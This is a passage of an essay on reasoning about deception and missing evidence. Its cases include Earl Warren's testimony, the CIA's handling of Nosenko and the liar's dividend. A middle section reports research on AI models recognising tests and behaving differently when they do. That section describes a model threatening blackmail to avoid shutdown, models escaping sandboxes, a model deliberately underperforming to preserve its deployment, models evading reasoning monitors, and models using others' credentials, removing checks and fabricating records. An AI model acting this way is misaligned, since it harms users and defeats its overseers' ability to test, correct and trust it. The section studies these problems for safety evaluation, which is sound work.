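This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and it is the same averaging rule that limited the prosecutor's convictions. The examiner with the 80% detection rate reports signs of forgery 12.5% of the time. The viewer's suspicion would be 64% after that report and is 2.3% after a report of no signs, and the weighted average is the 10% the viewer started with (0.125 × 64% + 0.875 × 2.3%). If finding signs would raise suspicion, finding none must lower it, because otherwise the average would be above 10%. The two changes can differ in size, and here the unlikely result would raise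 suspicion by 54 points while the likely one lowers it by about 8.

When a search has more than two possible results, an unusually clean one can be suspicious. Suppose 80% of genuine recordings have ordinary glitches, such as dropped frames, and 20% are spotless. Of forged recordings, 30% show plain signs of forgery, 10% have ordinary glitches and 60% are spotless. If the prior probability of forgery is 10%, a spotless recording raises it to 25%.

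This is consistent with the rule, because ordinary glitches would have lowered the probability to 1.4%. The unanimous witnesses in Gunn and colleagues' model were suspicious for the same reason. A viewer who is told that the examiner found no plain signs of forgery, but not whether there were glitches, should still become less suspicious and put the probability at 7%.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

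On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified to a congressional committee that was considering the removal of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Nobody had committed sabotage in the state, which reassured some people, but Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him that the enemy was timing its sabotage, as it had timed Pearl Harbor. The government went on to remove and confine about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

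Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this testimony to illustrate the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Warren would surely have treated an act of sabotage as evidence of a plot, so the absence of sabotage had to be evidence against one. The next table shows this with invented priors, chosen so that Warren's hypothesis fits the quiet weeks as well as possible.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | After |
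|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 70% | 1 | 85% |
| Saboteurs who strike as soon as they can | 20% | 0.1 | 2% |
| A disciplined group waiting for a signal | 10% | 1 | 12% |

The probability of a plot of either kind falls from 30% to 15%.

Part of Warren's argument is correct. The quiet made a disciplined group slightly more likely, and anyone who already knew there was a plot would have been right to infer that it was well organised. If a coordinated attack would do ten times as much damage as scattered sabotage, the quiet also raises the expected damage, but only by about 4%.

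Warren's main claim can't be defended. Eleven quiet weeks are at least as probable if there is no plot as if a group is waiting, so they can't favour a waiting group over no plot. The limit on the prosecutor's success applies here too, because the more likely an observation was beforehand, the less it can raise the probability of any hypothesis. In the table, the quiet was 82% likely beforehand, so it could make a hypothesis at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2, times as probable. For the quiet to be strong evidence of a waiting group, Warren would have had to be almost certain in December that sabotage would occur by February, and therefore that there was a plot.

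An intercepted order telling agents to hold back until March could have justified his fear, but the evidence would then have been the order, and the absence of sabotage would only have been consistent with it. A complete absence of incidents might also have suggested discipline if peaceful communities normally produced a few accidents that looked like sabotage. But then a normal number of such accidents should have reassured him, and he gave no sign that it would. *Personal Justice Denied*, a federal commission's 1980s review of the removals, reported no documented act of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans or resident Japanese aliens on the West Coast. The CIA's treatment of the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko in the 1960s raised a similar problem.

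### How well people detect lies

Questioning someone and watching how they answer is a weak way to search for deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, in real time and without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

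These rates determine how much a judge's impression should count. A verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2, and a verdict of "truthful" has one of 0.53/0.61, or about 0.87. Suppose the warehouse viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the night guard is lying. If the guard seems honest under questioning, that probability should fall only to about 9%, and if he seems shifty, it should rise only to about 12%.

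Overall accuracy depends on how common lies are. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. DePaulo and colleagues reported in 1997 that judges' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, concluded that people detect lies poorly mainly because liars and honest people behave much alike, not because judges rely on the wrong cues. Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection*, ran nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. People who judged intuitively did no better than chance, but those who considered only how detailed each account was could consistently tell lies from truths. That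 advantage might shrink if the speakers knew what the judges were looking for.

### AI systems that recognise a test

Developers search for deception in AI systems partly by placing a system in an invented situation and recording what it does. Some systems may recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, the search is less likely to detect deception, so finding none is weaker evidence that the system is honest.

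One way to measure this awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine language models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks with software tools, it scored 0.95, while human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models answered "test" too often, which becomes dangerous when an agent mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

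A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so developers also count how often a model raises the possibility unprompted. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's model called out the evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of cases, far more often than earlier models.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about testing is a poor way to track recognition. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises findings from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity found it considering, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model's remarks about testing rose by about 30% compared with an earlier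 model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and different wording in them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

The signs have become more common in newer models. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them than GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did.

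Mythos 5.2 also behaved much better than its predecessors when Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may have become less willing to break out, better at recognising that kind of test, or both. Opus 5.5 scored almost as low, at 3.3%, while voicing suspicion less often, so a model can apparently score low without voicing an unusual amount of suspicion. But Opus 5.5 might have recognised the tests without saying so.

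If a system behaves perfectly in tests that it recognises and normally in the others, its true rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by the share of tests that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 29% of the tests, a measured rate of 3% would mean a true rate of about 4%. If it recognises 80%, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of 15%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate would be zero whatever the true rate was.

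This correction assumes that researchers can measure recognition, and that the system recognises serious tests no more often than trivial ones. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Mythos Preview made clear remarks about testing mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to indicate a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

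### Whether recognition changes behaviour

NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers interfered with the internal representations of Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did under normal conditions. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts are active inside the model before it writes anything, and found "fake" and "fictional" among them. When they suppressed the patterns for these and related concepts, the model threatened blackmail "some of the time".

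This is evidence that the perfect record depended partly on recognising the test, but without a rate we can't tell how much. The scenario was fictional, so the intervention removed a correct belief, and it may also have changed how the model processed the emails in other ways. Anthropic had reported a similar experiment when it released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer, suppressing the related representations increased misbehaviour in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore seemed to explain only some of the model's improvement.

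Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which increased and decreased test awareness inside several openly available models, notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if the requests appear to have no real consequences.

OpenAI found that all six models it studied succeeded less often in a safety test than in comparable situations in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the details. The test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the comparison cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 57.0%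 to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. The success rate was 61.3% in attempts where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. It was 22.8% where the model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, presumably because it may then treat the warning as one of those instructions. These figures are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

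A small outside test seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible, because the models came from a different developer and the added sentence hinted at what the test measured. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

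OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that evaluation awareness may lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in production. It also reports that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for ranking them. However, the test cases were matched only approximately to real ones, and the comparison included only six models. Even a test that ranks models correctly may give a poor estimate of how often any one of them misbehaves.

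### Recognising a test and deceiving the tester

A system that recognises a test is deceiving the tester only if it chooses its behaviour in order to give the tester a false belief. A pupil who works more carefully because there is an exam isn't deceiving the teacher, although the teacher may learn little about how the pupil works at home.

Anthropic doubted that Sonnet 4.5 wanted to fool evaluators and thought that recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. The experiments that suppressed this recognition fit that explanation, but they also fit a deliberate performance, because removing the recognition would end both the added salience and the performance.

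Some observations are closer to deception. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Meta's model Muse Spark named its likely testers in its reasoning, took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. The post also reports that METR, another testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" and named evaluation awareness as its main concern.

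A system's motive makes little difference when estimating how it will behave in real use, because a test it recognises can mislead whatever the motive. The motive matters more when predicting what would improve the system's behaviour. If recognising a test reminds the system to behave well, a reminder in real use might help too. If the system is trying to mislead its testers, better behaviour after a reminder may only show that it believes somebody is checking.

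Even when testers find something wrong, they may not be able to tell which explanation is right. While running Fable 5.2 through a larger benchmark, peralice at first suspected that the automated grader was wrongly flagging the model for cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in those descriptions differed from those in the code. The post calls this lying, but confirming that would require knowing what the model believed about its code and why it wrote the descriptions.

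### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem for methods that try to predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily relying on its behaviour. A common proposal is a probe, a program that classifies the system's internal activity as honest or deceptive. To measure a probe's detection rate, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these.

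They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Much misleading behaviour doesn't qualify. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. To find out whether the dog is more like the poker player, its owner could look openly sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector might catch trained responses like this and miss strategic deception, or the reverse.

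Role-play also makes labels uncertain. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied there had been one, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, like a scene in a novel. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in deployment, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers when asked who had probably written the prompts.

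A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If being told it was Qwen changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Wrong labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the labelled examples and raises false alarms for 1% of honest systems. If the prior probability of deception is 10%, a clean result would lower it to 0.6%. But if most of the labelled examples were role-play, and the detector catches only 20% of strategic deception, the probability should fall only to 8%. Without confirmed examples of strategic deception, the developer can't tell which figure is right.

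Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but a researcher still has to establish what the model believes.
- They could take labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. A stated intention to deceive is usually clear. But these labels count all unstated deception as honest, so a detector that notices only stated intentions would appear to be perfect.
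- They could train a false belief into a model and then train it to hide that belief. They would have to check that the training had worked, and the better the model hides the belief, the harder this becomes.
- They could study agents doing realistic work, whose actions may contradict their words. But there are often many possible explanations for what such an agent does, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.
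- They could hope that a detector trained on simple deception also works on strategic deception. It might, but showing that it does would require the missing examples.

Smith and colleagues think most of these approaches are worth pursuing but don't expect them to be enough. Several of the difficulties stem from how hard it is to infer a model's beliefs from its actions. An observer who knows what an animal wants can use its actions to infer what it believes. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so the same action has many possible explanations.

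In 2025, models reportedly still mostly needed to write out their reasoning to deceive in complicated ways, so monitors could check that reasoning for signs of deception. This advantage may be shrinking. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

Developers can also use searches that don't depend on the system mistaking a test for real use. According to Kumari, Anthropic plans to keep monitoring systems after release as a separate source of evidence. OpenAI monitors real work and gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for failures in adjustable test environments. Those audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

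OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. If a test has found no deception, monitoring that also finds none adds the most evidence when it would catch the deceivers the test would miss, and adds none when the same deceivers would escape both.

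## When suspicion explains away all evidence

Finding no deception should lower suspicion, but a determined viewer can stay suspicious by changing what they suspect. Suppose a viewer is sure that the footage of the lorry is forged. When an examiner finds nothing wrong with it, the viewer concludes that the forger must be unusually skilled. If the driver says he made the trip, the forger must have bribed him. If the warehouse's books record the departure, the forger must have altered them, and if a stock count shows that a load has gone, the forger must have moved the goods as well.

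The amended hypothesis always fits the evidence, because the viewer chose each amendment to make it fit. But each amendment makes the hypothesis less probable, since only some forgers are skilled and bribe drivers. Suppose the viewer starts with a 10% chance that the footage is forged. Suppose also that half of all forgers could fool the examiner, that half of those would also have bribed the driver, and that each further amendment halves the number again. Finally, suppose that genuine footage was certain to produce the reassuring results.

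| Amendments | Prior for the amended hypothesis | Probability of a forger after the results | What a viewer who ignores the cost believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Skilled | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Skilled, bribed the driver | 2.5% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Skilled, bribed the driver, altered the books | 1.25% | 1.4% | 10% |
| All of these, and moved the goods | 0.6% | 0.7% | 10% |

After ten amendments the probability would be about one in 9,200. The viewer could get the same answer by leaving the prior alone and giving each result a probability of only one half under the original hypothesis, "some forger runs the feed". The mistake is to do neither, which leaves the probability of a forger too high.

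A vague suspicion can still lose support. Someone who says at the outset that the deceiver might arrange either result of a yes-or-no check has given the actual result a probability of about one half, so the suspicion loses support to any hypothesis that made that result more probable. Suspicion of a deceiver who always imitates an honest source, like the perfect forger, doesn't lose support this way, but the viewer has to decide at the start how probable such a deceiver is.

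Innocent explanations can also be protected by explaining away evidence. If the driver denies making the trip and the viewer replies that he must have forgotten, the hypothesis that the footage is genuine has also become narrower. The hypothesis that has needed the less probable additions is weakened more.

### The Nosenko case

Some CIA officers defended a hypothesis of this kind for much of the 1960s. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who followed the case at the time and later reviewed its files, described it in a classified study, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). Clark's *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al* reproduces the study on a forum about the Kennedy assassination.

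In June 1962 Yuriy Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, approached the CIA in Geneva. His work in Moscow was to watch and recruit American diplomats and visitors. He went home after a few meetings. When he returned to Geneva in January 1964, he wanted to defect at once, and he said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. Oswald had once lived in the Soviet Union, and Nosenko assured the Americans that the KGB had played no part in the killing.

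By then Nosenko's handlers already thought the KGB had sent him. Another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had defected in December 1961 and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. He also expected false defectors to support a mole, a Soviet agent inside American intelligence. In 1962 Nosenko described about ten operations that Golitsyn had reported, which looked like an attempt to divert the investigations. Nosenko also said that the KGB had caught Pyotr Popov, a CIA source in Soviet military intelligence, by monitoring the post. Officers who believed that a mole had betrayed Popov took this for a cover story.

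James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, built these suspicions into a theory that he and Golitsyn called the Master Plan and critics later called the monster plot. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), Angleton concluded that moles had made every CIA operation against the Soviet Union worthless. Golitsyn told the CIA's director that there might be 30 moles, and maintained that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was a deception.

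The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States in February 1964. In April it confined him and began a hostile interrogation. At the end of the year it moved him to a specially built unit at Camp Peary, a CIA site in Virginia. Heuer writes that the interrogators used psychological intimidation and physical hardship but not physical abuse. The examiner who gave Nosenko his first lie-detector test later said he had instructions to break Nosenko's story. Nosenko admitted to several lies, including one about his rank, but he never said that the KGB had sent him.

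In February 1967 Tennent Bagley, deputy chief of the CIA's Soviet division, set out the case against Nosenko in an 835-page report that listed hundreds of gaps and contradictions in his story. Gordon Stewart, who reviewed the report for the CIA's leaders, thought it read like a prosecutor's brief. Bruce Solie, a security officer, then questioned Nosenko again for nine months, this time in a friendly way, and concluded in October 1968 that he was a genuine defector. Three officers from the Soviet division re-examined the contradictions, and two of them agreed with Solie. The CIA released Nosenko in March 1969, after more than three years of isolation, and put him on its payroll as a consultant.

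Two later investigations supported Solie. John Hart came out of retirement in 1976 to lead one of them. In a study that the CIA released in 2019, he wrote that the doubts about Nosenko "were of our own making". Jack Fieldhouse answered Bagley's arguments point by point in 1981.

### Why nothing Nosenko said could clear him

Nosenko gave the CIA leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners who had interested the KGB. Golitsyn had said in general terms that the American embassy in Moscow was bugged, but Nosenko specified which offices and where the microphones were. Workers opened the walls and found 52, 47 of them still active.

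A deceiver has to give up something to seem credible, but the more valuable it is, the less likely he is to give it up. The value of Nosenko's information should therefore have lowered suspicion, but for believers in the plot, Heuer writes, it "measured only the magnitude of the deception to come". They reasoned that the more the KGB seemed to be giving away, the more important the mole had to be.

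This amendment made the theory less probable, but the believers didn't lower their confidence in it. The KGB was more likely to give up a few old agents to protect a mole than to give up dozens of good ones. One officer began to doubt the plot when he learned that a senior East European officer had been giving the CIA important Warsaw Pact documents for years. Others concluded that the deception was even bigger than they had thought.

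The believers also judged Nosenko's information in a way that never let it count in his favor. If Golitsyn had already reported an operation, they gave Nosenko no credit for reporting it, because the KGB knew it was no longer secret. If nobody else had reported it, they called the information doubtful because nobody could confirm it. When he admitted lying, they treated the admission as an attempt to explain away the problems they had found in his story.

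As Royden describes the theory, any Soviet intelligence officer who vouched for Nosenko was by definition another plant. On this theory, Golitsyn was the only KGB defector telling the truth, because only he disagreed with the rest. Hart observed that this left no independent sources to check anything against. In the terms used for the cameras, the theory had raised the probability of common control to 1, so the likelihood ratio from any number of agreeing witnesses could be at most 1.

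Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends of his, the Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev. The CIA had separate information that both might be open to an approach. Hart found that the Soviet division counted this confirmation most heavily against the two men, because it suggested that the KGB was offering them as bait.

### Heuer's five criteria for judging deception

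Heuer wanted to know why capable officers who had studied the same case reached opposite conclusions. He found that they had relied on different criteria, which led them to look at different evidence.

The theory of the plot began with **motive**, a criterion that asks whether the adversary had a reason to deceive, an opportunity and the means. In the early 1960s the KGB seemed to have all three. Kim Philby and George Blake had spied for it inside British intelligence, and Heinz Felfe had run West German counterintelligence against the Soviet Union while working for Moscow. Two defectors had reported a Soviet agent in American intelligence. But these facts show only that deception was possible. Most people could gain by cheating on their taxes, and many don't. Heuer therefore recommends checking whether the adversary regularly uses the kind of deception suspected. Hart found no record of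 the Soviet Union successfully infiltrating a major non-Communist government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, although a plant who was never caught would leave no record either.

Bagley's report relied on anomalies and inconsistencies, meaning departures from what an analyst considers normal. Analysts who use this criterion underestimate the role of accidents and poor translation, and overestimate their own knowledge of the other side. Nosenko had described an American sergeant as someone who repaired code machines. The CIA wrongly recorded the man as a mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected this, his interrogators accused him of changing his story. He had also called himself the *zamestitel* of his section. They translated this as "deputy", though it can also mean an assistant, and faulted him for not knowing what an American deputy would know.

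An anomaly is evidence of deception only if a plant is more likely to produce it than a genuine defector, and some of Nosenko's anomalies were probably less likely to come from a plant. He gave three different dates for joining the KGB, partly to hide that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism. A plant would presumably have memorised one date. Nosenko was also ignorant of some operations that the CIA already knew about, and the KGB would have briefed a plant on those.

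Nosenko's defenders also amended their hypothesis. They attributed the problems in his story to bad translations, a misunderstood job title and his being a minister's spoiled son whose family connections had saved his career. But investigators could check several of these explanations separately. They made a faithful transcript of the tapes, researched the Russian title and later learned from an independent source about Nosenko's privileged and troubled schooldays. Evidence for an amendment makes it more probable, so adding it lowers the probability of the whole hypothesis by less. The belief that the KGB controlled each new witness had no such support.

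With the **litmus test**, an analyst compares a doubtful source with one of known reliability. This works well if the standard is right. The Soviet division treated Nosenko's guilt as certain and rejected sources who supported him, so one error spread to about a dozen cases. Yuriy Loginov, a KGB officer trained to live abroad under a false identity, had volunteered to help the CIA. He supported parts of Nosenko's story, and the CIA arranged for South Africa to arrest him. In July 1969 he resisted for four hours at a prisoner exchange before going back to the KGB. Later reports suggested the KGB may have executed him. Heuer saw every reason to believe he was genuine.

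Solie relied on **cost accounting**, which compares what an adversary would lose through a deception with what it could gain. He reached what Heuer considers the right conclusion about Nosenko. But an adversary could always have a goal worth any sacrifice, so the method is most likely to fail in the rare case where the stakes are highest. Large losses can be evidence against deception, but small losses aren't evidence for it, because a source who gives away little may be honest and know little.

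Heuer calls the last criterion the **predictive test**. The analyst uses the deception hypothesis to predict what will happen next and checks whether it does. Nobody did this explicitly in Nosenko's case, but the hypothesis of a plot implied that he would probably confess, that investigators would find the mole, and that his leads would expose only agents the KGB no longer needed. The first two didn't happen, and a significant number of the leads exposed valuable agents. None of these failures was decisive, since even a plant might hold out, but together they should have lowered confidence that there was a plot.

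A successful prediction can also mislead. Golitsyn had predicted that someone like Nosenko would appear, and someone did. But genuine KGB officers also defected from time to time, and one who knew about some of the same operations as Golitsyn would have fitted the prediction equally well. A prediction tests a theory only if the rival theory implies a different outcome. Prediction is also of little use once the case is over and nothing is left to predict.

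Heuer thought that a complete analysis needed all five. He had believed in the plot himself in 1965 and began to doubt it as one expectation after another failed. He still held that, given what the CIA knew at the time, it would have been irresponsible not to take the theory seriously, but he thought the error was to stop questioning it.

### Bagley's dissent and the case of Aldrich Ames

Bagley never accepted the CIA's verdict. In 1981 he sent its new director a long paper called "Why Nosenko Is a Plant—and Why It Matters", and he returned to the argument in his book *Spy Wars* (2007). In the discussion that Clark began, a critic of Heuer quotes Bagley's point about a document that Nosenko brought to Geneva in 1964. It authorised Nosenko to travel in search of a fugitive and gave his rank as lieutenant colonel. Nosenko later admitted he had been only a captain. Boastfulness might explain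 why he lied about his rank, but not why an official document signed by the head of his directorate gave the same false rank. Bagley also asked why Nosenko still had the document, since KGB rules required him to hand it in.

Nosenko's account of Oswald is even harder to explain. He said the KGB had never interviewed Oswald, a former Marine radar operator, or checked whether he was an American agent before letting him stay in the Soviet Union. Hart defended Nosenko as a source but told Congress that his reporting on Oswald was "incredible". Heuer considered this account the most significant remaining mystery. Heuer also acknowledged that Hart had not really answered those who called Nosenko a plant, because Hart thought their handling of the case had discredited them.

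These points should raise the probability that the KGB sent Nosenko, but they have to outweigh the information he gave away and the silence of later defectors. Heuer argues that a deception on the scale of the master plot could not have stayed hidden for 25 years while KGB officers kept defecting. A narrower theory, that the KGB sent Nosenko only to deny any link with Oswald, needs another reason for his first approach to the CIA, which came 17 months before the assassination.

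The CIA may also have overcorrected for its mistake. An introduction printed with Heuer's study says that the exoneration of Nosenko contributed to a permanent rejection of Angleton's views, and eventually to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames. Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. The introduction gives no evidence for this claim, and the delay may have had other causes. But if officers did reason this way, they were wrong to, because showing that Nosenko was genuine removed one argument for a mole in the 1960s but gave almost no evidence about whether a different officer might turn traitor twenty years later.

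Dmitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, suffered from both kinds of mistake. He was one of the most productive Soviet sources the CIA ever had, but Angleton insisted that the KGB controlled him. According to Royden, the Soviet authorities arrested and executed him after Ames and Robert Hanssen, a Soviet spy in the FBI, confirmed his treason.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

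*Remembering Richards J Heuer* reports that Heuer feared his position on Nosenko would hold back his career in operations. In 1975 he was thinking of leaving for a doctorate when a neighbour suggested a CIA unit that developed methods of political analysis. He later became known for one such method, the eight-step procedure he describes in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses (step 1) and the evidence (step 2), and marks in a table how well each item fits each hypothesis (step 3). The analyst then revises the table and removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well (step 4), tries to reject hypotheses rather than confirm one (step 5), and checks how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong or deceptive (step 6). Finally, the analyst reports the alternatives as well as the favourite (step 7) and names future events that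 would change the conclusion (step 8).

A small table for Nosenko might look like this. The ratings are illustrative but mostly follow Heuer's reasoning about the case.

| Evidence | KGB plant | Genuine and accurate | Genuine but boastful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became upset under hostile questioning | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gave three dates for joining the KGB | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Didn't know of some embassy operations | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
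| Exposed valuable KGB agents | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Gave an implausible account of Oswald | Fits | Fits poorly | Unclear |

The top row, Nosenko's distress, does not help decide between the hypotheses, although the interrogators had counted it against him. They also neglected one hypothesis in the table, that he was a genuine defector who exaggerated. Someone who considers only "plant" and "truthful" will take every lie as proof of a plant.

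Analysis of competing hypotheses became popular before anyone had tested it much. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, noted that there was little evidence on how analysts applied such techniques or whether they worked. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six experiments and concluded that the method as a whole did little or nothing to improve judgements and might even worsen them, although parts of it might help. It advises intelligence organisations against requiring the method. In a trial of the version that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, the method did not significantly reduce the share of participants who showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

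One possible reason is that marks such as "fits" and "fits poorly" are a crude substitute for likelihood ratios. An item may fit two hypotheses and still be ten times more probable under one of them. Counting the poor fits also ignores the priors and gives a slip of memory the same weight as 47 working microphones. A table doesn't prevent biased ratings either. A believer in the master plot had already decided that the KGB would sacrifice anything for it, and so would have written "fits" beside the valuable agents in the first column. The experiments mostly concern general accuracy and bias, so they don't show whether listing a neglected hypothesis would have helped in a case like Nosenko's.

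### The liar's dividend

People can misuse the possibility of deception in the other direction, by dismissing real evidence as fabricated. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit that a guilty person gains from doing this. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, described recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. (An AI agent that assumes it is in a test might similarly explain away signs that a system is real.)

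Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults each learned about one of four real scandals involving politicians, most from a text report and about 3,500 from a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One type of response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally.

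Both types increased support for the politician across party lines when the scandal was reported in text. False claims of fakery also raised support more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a simple denial. They mostly failed against video, although the appeal to supporters had some success there in one study. In another experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

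The claims didn't consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they generally didn't reduce trust in the media. Some participants may therefore have wanted an excuse to keep supporting the politician more than a reason to change their beliefs. The claims failed against video, which is encouraging but may not last. The results appeared in February 2024, and people who have since seen many convincing synthetic clips may find the excuse easier to accept.

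A viewer should give such a denial little weight, because guilty and innocent people both have reason to make it. Suppose a video is 90% likely to be genuine. If every politician shown in a forged video would call it fake, and 80% of those shown in a genuine one would do the same, the denial lowers that figure only to 88%. A politician who says only "it could be a deepfake" has offered no evidence about this particular video. If the original file and several independent witnesses then support the video, the claim of forgery needs amendments, which should make it less probable, just as Angleton's amendments should have made his theory less probable.

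### Checks on one's own suspicion

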